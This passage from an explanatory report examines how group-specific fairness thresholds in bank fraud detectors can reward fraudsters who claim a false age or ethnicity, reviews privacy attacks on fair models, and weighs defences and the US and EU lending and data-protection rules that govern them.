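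|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, gender | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Public health insurance, age group | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Income in Texas, race | 69.0% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 69.3% |

Equal opportunity helped the attacker least because it constrains only the positive cases, which were a minority in these data. Predictive equality constrains the negative cases. In the bank-account fraud data, these are about 99% of the records, so the correction could use nearly every record.

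Keeping the criterion secret did not prevent the attack. In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, the attacker measured the model's fairness on the separate sample under several criteria and assumed that the bank had used the one with the smallest gap. This guess was correct in 80% to 100% of runs when the bank had used demographic parity and in 86% to 100% when it had used predictive equality. Equal opportunity was harder to identify, but a wrong guess could still help the attacker. On the Adult data, the attacker often mistook it for predictive equality and reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% using the correct criterion, because predictive equality covered more people.

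Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. This doesn't stop the correction either, because the correction relies on rates for whole groups, which remain visible when individual records are protected.

The attacker needs a lot of data, though. Someone who has stolen a bank's training records will usually have the dates of birth too, so they have no reason to reconstruct anyone's age. The attack is a more realistic threat to an attribute such as ethnicity, if the bank stores it separately.

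### Comparing a model before and after it becomes fair

Other attacks use only a model's outputs or internal features for individual records. The attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or what a person's sensitive attribute is (attribute inference).

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on models that sorted photographs of faces. One task was to recognise smiles, with a training set that contained nine images of one gender for every image of the other. They attacked the original model, the fair model, and then both together. The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly for this task. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

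| What the attacker guesses | Original model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in the training data | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gender, from the model's scores | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Gender, from the model's internal features | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

The fair model leaked less than the original under standard attacks because fairness training had made it less confident about most of its training data. But the training had also moved the two genders' scores in different directions, so for an attacker with both models, the change in a person's score was a good clue to their gender. Having both models was barely better than having the original alone for working out whether someone was in the training data.

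An attacker could collect both sets of scores by querying a service before and after its owner corrected a bias. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could report the bias to prompt the correction. The attack is harder if the service returns only decisions or rounded scores. Differential privacy does help against this attack, because the attack exploits how closely a model fits individual records. Differential privacy cut the accuracy of guessing gender from both models' scores to 57.3%, but it also made the models less accurate at their main task.

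Results from photographs may not apply to fraud detectors. Tian and colleagues note that Chang and Shokri, working mostly with decision trees, had earlier found that fairness made membership easier to infer. Many fraud detectors, including those that FairGBM produces, consist of decision trees. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) help to explain the disagreement in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*. They tested fairness methods applied before, during and after training, and found that the effect on membership inference depended on the method, the type of model and the size of the group. There is also some evidence of a benefit, as *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that further training for fairness makes it harder to infer properties of the training data as a whole.

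### Could these leaks help with spoofing?

These attacks extract information about real customers, who lose their privacy even if nobody commits fraud. A spoofer instead gives the bank a false group to pass its checks, and the bank bears most of the loss. The attacks can reveal only what the bank recorded, so if an account was opened with a stolen identity, even a perfect reconstruction would return the victim's age, not the thief's.

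Someone planning to spoof would therefore gain little from the reconstructed attributes. A stolen identity normally comes with a date of birth, and the fraudster needs to know which group passes more often, not which group a particular customer belongs to. Ferry and colleagues' test for identifying a hidden criterion is more relevant, but the attacker must already know the groups and true outcomes of a sample of people. Sending matched applications is simpler and measures the spoofing gain directly.

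A fraudster could also compare two models by sending the same schemes before and after the bank introduces separate thresholds. In Case B, some frauds with older identities would start to pass and some with younger identities would start to fail, so the fraudster would learn that the bank had become more lenient towards older applicants. But the same pattern would appear in Case A, where a false age gains nothing.

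## Which defences work, what do they cost, and what does the law allow?

Declaring a false group pays when it earns a fraudster more than it costs. For each application, the condition is

spoofing gain × value of passing > extra cost of faking + expected extra penalty.

In Case B of the made-up example, the detector ignores declared age and the bank sets a separate threshold for each age group. A fraud then passes 60% of the time with an older identity and 36% of the time with a younger one. If passing gives the fraudster a €5,000 credit line, using an older identity instead of a younger one is worth an extra 0.24 × €5,000 = €1,200 on average.

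### Why penalties do so little

The costs on the right include only what the false age adds, because the fraudster would be committing fraud with either age. A court that convicts someone of identity theft is unlikely to add much to the sentence for choosing a victim aged 63 instead of 33. A separate fine for the false age deters fraudsters only if they are likely enough to pay it. A €10,000 fine cancels out the €1,200 gain if the authorities catch and fine 12% of the people who lie. If they catch one in a thousand, the fine has to be €1.2 million. Banks usually can't trace the culprit in account-opening fraud, so deterrence has to come mostly from the cost of faking.

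That cost may be very low. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues from a February 2026 security conference, gives black-market prices for accounts on payment platforms of about $21 for a newly registered account and $42 for a six-month-old one. These prices are for platform accounts, not stolen identities, but if an older victim's details also cost about $21 more than a younger victim's, the extra cost would be less than a fiftieth of what a fraudster gains by using the older age.

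More than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts to fake their features once the accounts became more expensive, according to statistics from the platform that worked with Tan and colleagues.

A cost that applies equally to every identity doesn't affect which age a fraudster picks, but it can stop the fraud. With a single threshold in Case B, a fraud earns 44% of €5,000 on average, or €2,200, so it wouldn't pay if every usable identity cost €2,500. With separate thresholds, an older identity earns €3,000 and would be worth buying at that price, while a younger one earns only €1,800. The fairness method can therefore make fraud profitable when the price of an identity would otherwise have prevented it.

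### Checking the applicant

A bank can check the declared date of birth against a government register, or take the date directly from the register. Taking it from the register also means honest applicants don't have to prove their age, though they then depend on the register being right. Both methods stop an applicant who types a false date, but not a thief who uses a real person's name and date of birth. To catch the thief, the bank has to check that the applicant is the person named, for example by comparing a live picture with an identity document or asking the applicant to visit a branch.

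Suppose every applicant has to take a check of this kind, and it catches half of all stolen identities. Frauds in Case B then pass 30% of the time with an older identity and 18% with a younger one. The bank misses half as many frauds as before, but an older identity is still worth €600 more. To remove fraudsters' preference for older identities, the bank would have to check people who declare an older age more strictly than everyone else, including the honest older people the fairness method was supposed to help.

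The bank can limit that burden by checking only the applicants whose declared age changes the decision. In Case B, these are the people who declare an older age and score between the two thresholds, 1.645 and 2.255. About 10% of honest older applicants fall in this range, or roughly 2,300 in every 100,000 applications. The check still gives them a chance to be approved, whereas a younger person with the same score would be refused outright. If the check caught every thief in that range, frauds would pass 36% of the time whichever age the thief declared. If it caught half, an older identity would still pass 48% of the time and be worth €600 more than a younger one.

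Nobody has tested this targeted check on real fraudsters. It would also miss frauds that score below 1.645, which pass whatever age the fraudster claims.

### People who can't prove who they are

Some honest people fail online identity checks because they have no way to prove who they are. A retired person may have let their passport and driving licence expire, a recent migrant may have documents that the bank's software can't read, and a homeless applicant may have lost their documents.

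A bank can overlook this harm if it counts only the detector's flags. Suppose that 5% of honest older applicants and 1% of honest younger ones fail the identity check, and that the detector then flags 5% of those who remain in each group. The false positive rates are equal, so the bank meets its fairness target. But the share of honest people it turns away is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8% for older applicants and 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 6.0% for younger ones. The bank should therefore count a failed check as a refusal when it compares the groups.

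More documents may not settle a disputed identity. A transgender applicant whose passport and form show different sexes may have answered truthfully, but a detector that treats the mismatch as a sign of fraud will penalise them. The Alberta driver who changed the gender on his identification to get cheaper insurance would have passed the same document check. For ethnicity, there is often no document to compare, and human judges disagree, as the appeals against Brazil's quota panels showed.

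A bank can lose fewer honest applicants by accepting other forms of proof, such as a branch visit, a letter from a social worker or a phone call to a known number. Fraudsters can exploit these alternatives too, so the bank has to decide how many honest applicants it is willing to lose to prevent that. It could reasonably accept weaker proof for a basic account with no credit line, because such an account is worth less to a fraudster, although it can still receive illicit payments.

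### Giving the declared age less influence

If a model uses age only in training, fraudsters gain nothing by entering a false date of birth. They can still gain by stealing an older person's whole identity, which was worth 26 points in the address-history example. Training methods that tolerate false group labels don't remove that gain either. Honest older people bear the burden if they lack the features that the model scores favourably.

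A bank that keeps separate thresholds can instead limit the gap between the miss rates. The table shows this for Case B, with the overall FPR held at about 5%. The last column shows what each gap is worth at a €5,000 credit line.

| Largest gap allowed between miss rates | Honest over-50s refused | Honest younger applicants refused | Fraud missed, older and younger identities | Value of an older identity |
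|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.0% | 5.0% | 60% and 36% | €1,200 |
| 10 points | 8.2% | 4.0% | 50% and 40% | €500 |
| 5 points | 9.5% | 3.6% | 47% and 42% | €250 |
| None allowed | 10.7% | 3.2% | 44% and 44% | €0 |

The limit works, but when it is set at 10 points, honest older applicants are again refused twice as often as younger ones. In Case A, where the ordinary model penalised a declared older age, separate thresholds leave no gap between the miss rates, so the limit would not reduce fairness. A bank should therefore find out which case it resembles before it gives up any fairness.

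The bank also has to measure the gap between the two groups' miss rates. The BAF-like data contain so few frauds that a direct comparison over 100,000 applications has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The estimate is even less certain because the bank rarely learns whether the applications it refused were fraudulent.

### Random thresholds

Randomness can make a detector harder to predict, and there is also a fairness argument for it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) models applicants who know the rule and can raise their scores with effort. With a fixed threshold, an applicant just within reach of it makes the effort and passes, while an almost identical applicant who starts slightly lower finds the effort too great and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions, every fixed threshold violates the requirement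 that similar people get similar treatment.

They fix this by drawing the threshold at random for each decision:

1. Choose how much the chance of acceptance may differ between people with similar features. This sets a maximum, L, for the probability density of the threshold at any point.
2. Divide the range of possible thresholds into K intervals, and calculate the expected error in each.
3. Find the probabilities that give the lowest total error, with no density above L. This is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly.
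4. For each applicant, draw an interval with those probabilities and then a threshold within it.

If L is 2 per point of score, for instance, the threshold has to spread over at least half a point, and two people whose scores differ by 0.1 can differ by at most 20 percentage points in their chance of acceptance. The method can also use a separate distribution of thresholds for each group while keeping acceptance rates equal across groups.

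This defence was designed for applicants who change their scores but stay in their own group, and it wouldn't help much against spoofing. Suppose the Case B bank draws each threshold from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and moves both curves so that each group's FPR stays at 5%. The bank then misses 62% of frauds with older identities and 39% of those with younger ones, so the gain from an older identity falls only from 24 percentage points to 23. The gain depends on the average leniency towards each group, which random noise leaves almost unchanged.

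Noise slows down an attacker who is testing the thresholds. The bank could also compute the random number from details that are hard to replace, such as the device and the name. The same applicant would then always get the same draw, so flagged fraudsters couldn't get a new one by resubmitting.

### Audits that make honesty pay

An audit checks some accounts after the bank has approved them. If the bank finds the lie before the fraudster spends the credit line, it can cancel the account, so the fraudster loses the value of passing even if nobody can trace or fine them. Let q be the chance of passing with each age, V the value of passing and F any fine that the bank or a court can actually collect. If faking costs nothing extra, telling the truth about age is at least as good when the share of passing liars that the audit catches is at least

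[q(older) − q(younger)] × V / [q(older) × (V + F)].

In Case B with no fine, that is 0.24 / 0.60 = 40%. A collectable fine of €5,000 would halve it to 20%. Against a thief who uses stolen identities, F is close to zero, so the bank needs the full 40%. It also has to audit quickly, because an audit that takes six months finds only empty accounts. The bank could start everyone on a credit line of €500 and raise it after the audit. This would cut the value of faking an older age to €120, but honest customers would also have to wait for their full credit.

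Applicants who lie about their age but aren't fraudsters are much easier to deter than fraudsters. A younger applicant who claims to be over 50 lowers their risk of refusal from 5% to 1.2%. If they lose the account when the lie is discovered, the audit needs to catch only about 4% of these applicants to deter them.

The bank can audit far fewer honest customers if it chooses accounts by score instead of at random. Even with a perfect check, random audits would have to include about 8,600 honest older customers per 100,000 applications to catch 40% of the fraudsters who pass. But 40% of the frauds that pass with an older identity have scores between the two thresholds, so auditing everyone in that range would catch the same share and involve only about 2,300 honest customers. This is the targeted check described above, carried out after approval.

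A few random audits outside the range are still useful because they show the bank what it is missing. They are also the only way to notice if fraudsters have learned to score just below 1.645.

### Limits on attempts, and tests before release

Banks can limit how many applications they accept from one device, phone number or address. This makes it harder for fraudsters to compare the two age groups by sending matched pairs of applications. But even three pairs give a 56% chance of seeing a difference in Case B, and a fraudster who learns the answer can sell it to others. Limits are more useful against people who keep resubmitting a failed scheme. They can also hurt honest people who share a device, phone number or address, such as care home residents, relatives in one flat or someone applying at a public library.

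Simulated spoofing is cheaper because applicants don't have to do anything. Before releasing a fair model, the bank rescores its known frauds with the age group switched, and then with entirely different identities. It can multiply the resulting spoofing gain by its credit line to express it in euros.

The test is fairly precise because each fraud serves as its own comparison. With 1,107 frauds, the margin of error around a 24-point gain is about two and a half points. The bank should also calculate the share of fraud it would miss if every fraudster chose the better age, as they would in a successful attack. It could refuse to release a fair model that does worse on this figure than the ordinary detector. That rule would block the fair model in Case B but not the one in Case A.

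The test can't predict entirely new schemes, and it can draw only on frauds the bank has discovered. Still, there is little reason to release a group-aware model without running the test first.

### Choosing features by a game

Tan and colleagues built a detector called GAMER on the idea that a feature deserves trust only if it costs a lot to fake. Several of them work at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. They treat each feature as a game in which the detector decides whether to use it and the fraudster decides whether to fake it. Faking a feature that the detector ignores is wasted money. The best strategy for the detector is to use feature i with probability

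pᵢ = min(1, Cᵢ / ΔUᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the cost of faking the feature and ΔUᵢ is the extra profit from faking it when the detector relies on it. If faking costs more than it earns, the detector always uses the feature. Otherwise it uses the feature just often enough that the fraudster gains nothing on average by faking it.

In their worked example, passing is worth $50 and faking one feature costs $4. The detector misses 25% of frauds without the feature. With it, the detector misses 20.7% if the feature is genuine and 37.6% if it is fake. These are the fraudster's average profits:

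| | Feature faked | Feature left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |

The extra profit from faking is $50 × (37.6% − 20.7%), or about $8.44, so the detector should use the feature $4/$8.44 = 47% of the time. The fraudster then earns about $11.50 whether or not they fake the feature, and fakes it only about a quarter of the time. Tan and colleagues print 45% and $11.34, which don't quite match their table. Against a detector that always uses the feature, the fraudster earns $14.80, and adversarial training lowers that only to $14.41.

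The full system works as follows:

1. Experts estimate the cost and profit of faking each feature.
2. One model, the Completer, trains on all the features. A second, the Selector, trains with features hidden at random according to the probabilities above.
3. Both models score each new transaction.
4. If the Completer flags the transaction, the flag stands, because nobody pays to fake a feature in order to be caught.
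5. If the two scores differ by more than they do for almost all genuine transactions, the system assumes that somebody faked a feature and uses the Selector's decision. Otherwise it uses the Completer's.

Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on transactions from a large online payment company, where a wave of attacks had doubled the rate of losses in January 2023. Over two months, its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of flags that are correct, was on average 67.5% higher than with traditional robustness methods. After deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. Regulatory data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so competitors probably bore some of the losses the company avoided.

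This is unusually good evidence for a defence because it includes real attacks and a real deployment. But the deployment figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company could explain part of the drop. The method also assumes that experts can state costs and profits precisely and that fraudsters fake each feature separately. The second assumption fails for stolen identities, because a fraudster who buys one gets the age, address history and credit record together.

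### Could a bank treat age in the same way?

Tan and colleagues didn't study fairness, but their formula applies directly to separate thresholds. Suppose the Case B bank uses them with probability p and otherwise applies the single threshold to everyone. An older identity is then worth p × €1,200 more than a younger one. To stop that from exceeding the extra cost of faking, c, the bank needs

p = min(1, c / €1,200).

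If an older identity costs €20 more, p is 1.7%, so the bank would almost never use its fairness method. Honest over-50s would have an FPR of 10.6%, down from 10.7%. If the extra cost were €600, p would be 50%, and the FPRs would be 7.9% for older applicants and 4.1% for younger ones.

The lottery offers about the same trade-off as limiting the gap between the miss rates. At p = 42%, an older identity is worth €500 and the bank refuses 8.3% of honest older applicants, almost exactly as under the fixed 10-point limit. But the fixed limit gives two identical applicants the same answer, so a bank has little reason to prefer the lottery.

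Another difference is that hiding an ordinary feature, as GAMER does, loses some evidence about fraud, while hiding age from a bank's fairness thresholds withdraws protection from honest older applicants because thieves are impersonating people like them. The formula is more useful for working out how much verification a bank needs. A check that adds €1,200 to the cost of using an older identity would let the bank apply the fair thresholds to everyone.

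GAMER's comparison of two models may be easier to adopt. A bank could assess each application with and without the age-specific threshold, and ask for more proof of age only when the decisions differ.

### American lending rules

The defences a bank may use depend on the attribute. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. These rules apply to a bank account only if it involves credit, like the credit line in this example. Regulation B's definition of a credit transaction, reproduced by Lexaris, includes "investigation procedures", so the regulation probably covers a fraud check on a credit application.

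The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for official monitoring, mainly of home loans and small-business loans, and for lenders testing their own compliance. In such a test, the lender must tell applicants that they needn't answer, and must also tell them if it plans to record their group from their appearance or surname if they decline. Age isn't on the list, so a bank can ask for a date of birth and check it.

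The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits a lender from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The lender therefore can't set separate thresholds for men and women or for ethnic groups. It also may not consider an applicant's refusal to state these characteristics, so it can't treat a blank answer as suspicious.

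A separate rule for age allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use it as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count against anyone aged 62 or over. Any system for evaluating creditworthiness may favour people in that group. A lender can use separate scorecards for different ages, provided that the system doesn't assign a negative value to older applicants as a class.

The text leaves unclear whether a fraud score counts as part of evaluating creditworthiness. If it does, these rules push banks towards Case B, because they forbid the age penalty in Case A, at least for people aged 62 or over, and allow a more lenient threshold for the same people. Without the penalty, that threshold gives fraudsters a reason to claim an older age. Setting the age cutoff at 62 rather than 50 would also be legally safer for a bank, because § 1002.6 generally allows better terms from a younger age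 only under a special-purpose credit programme.

The targeted identity check is harder to judge. Only older applicants face it, which looks like worse treatment, but a younger applicant with the same score would be refused. A bank would have a weaker legal defence if it approved older customers on the same terms as everyone else and then audited them at random.

A CFPB final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without enough justification, which lawyers call disparate impact. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. The rule took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer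 Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

The change gives lenders less legal reason to equalise error rates, and it may have made one common way of doing so riskier. The official commentary in § 1002.6 still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics if the lender designed them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics. A group-blind model trained to lower women's FPR relies on features that correlate with sex, and the lender chose the training method to get that result. The lender could argue that it was only correcting an error, but the word "advantaging" still creates a real legal risk. The same method is safer for age because of the rule on favouring older applicants.

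Two lawsuits are challenging the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate-impact claims because home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to allow such claims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026).

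### European data and AI rules

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. As listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover race and ethnicity, health, genetics, sex life or orientation, union membership, political, religious and philosophical views, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age and sex aren't included, so a bank can use either to measure or correct its fraud detector under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an exception to use ethnicity.

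The EU's AI Act created such an exception for correcting bias, but at first only for providers of "high-risk" systems, which mostly excluded fraud detectors. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*). Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, summarising European Commission guidelines that may not be final, says the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. Exempt banks avoided the duties of a high-risk system, but they also didn't get the permission to use ethnicity data that came with those duties.

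The Digital Omnibus on AI closed this gap in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted the old provision, Article 10(5), and put a broader one in its place, Article 4a. Providers of other AI systems, and the organisations that use them, may now process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They don't have to look for such bias. If they do use the data, they have to meet six conditions:

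1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the data have strong security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
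6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit a method that uses ethnicity in training and then discards it, but not separate thresholds, because the bank would need each applicant's ethnicity at every decision and could never discard the data. The fourth condition may also be a problem for banks that buy their detectors from a specialist firm, because either the firm would have to correct the bias without seeing the data or the bank would have to correct it itself.

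Article 4a gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A fraud detector that retrains on its own refusals is one, so a bank can reasonably argue for checking it repeatedly. But repeated checks are difficult if the bank has to delete the data after each correction.

The permission doesn't cover detecting applicants who lie about who they are. Comparing an applicant's face with a passport photo serves to verify identity, and biometric data used to identify someone is itself a special category. A bank therefore needs a different exception to use this check, which works best against stolen identities. It also needs to comply with discrimination law, because being allowed to hold data about a group doesn't entitle it to treat that group differently.

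The table gives a reading of what these rules allow in December 2026.

| Defence | US lending: age | US lending: sex or ethnicity | EU data and AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the declared attribute | Allowed | The lender usually can't ask for it | Allowed for age and sex; ethnicity and face matching need an exception |
| Keep separate thresholds but limit the miss-rate gap | Probably allowed if it favours people aged 62 or over | Prohibited | Allowed for age and sex, subject to discrimination law; a poor fit for ethnicity |
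| Use the attribute in training only | Probably allowed | Risky | Allowed; ethnicity only under Article 4a |
| Simulate spoofing before release | Allowed | Possible with self-test data | Allowed; ethnicity only where bias correction strictly requires it |
| Random audits and attempt limits that ignore the group | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under ordinary data-protection rules |

A system that assesses credit as well as fraud may still be high-risk in Europe, but the Omnibus moved the deadlines for the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The GDPR may change too. A separate proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
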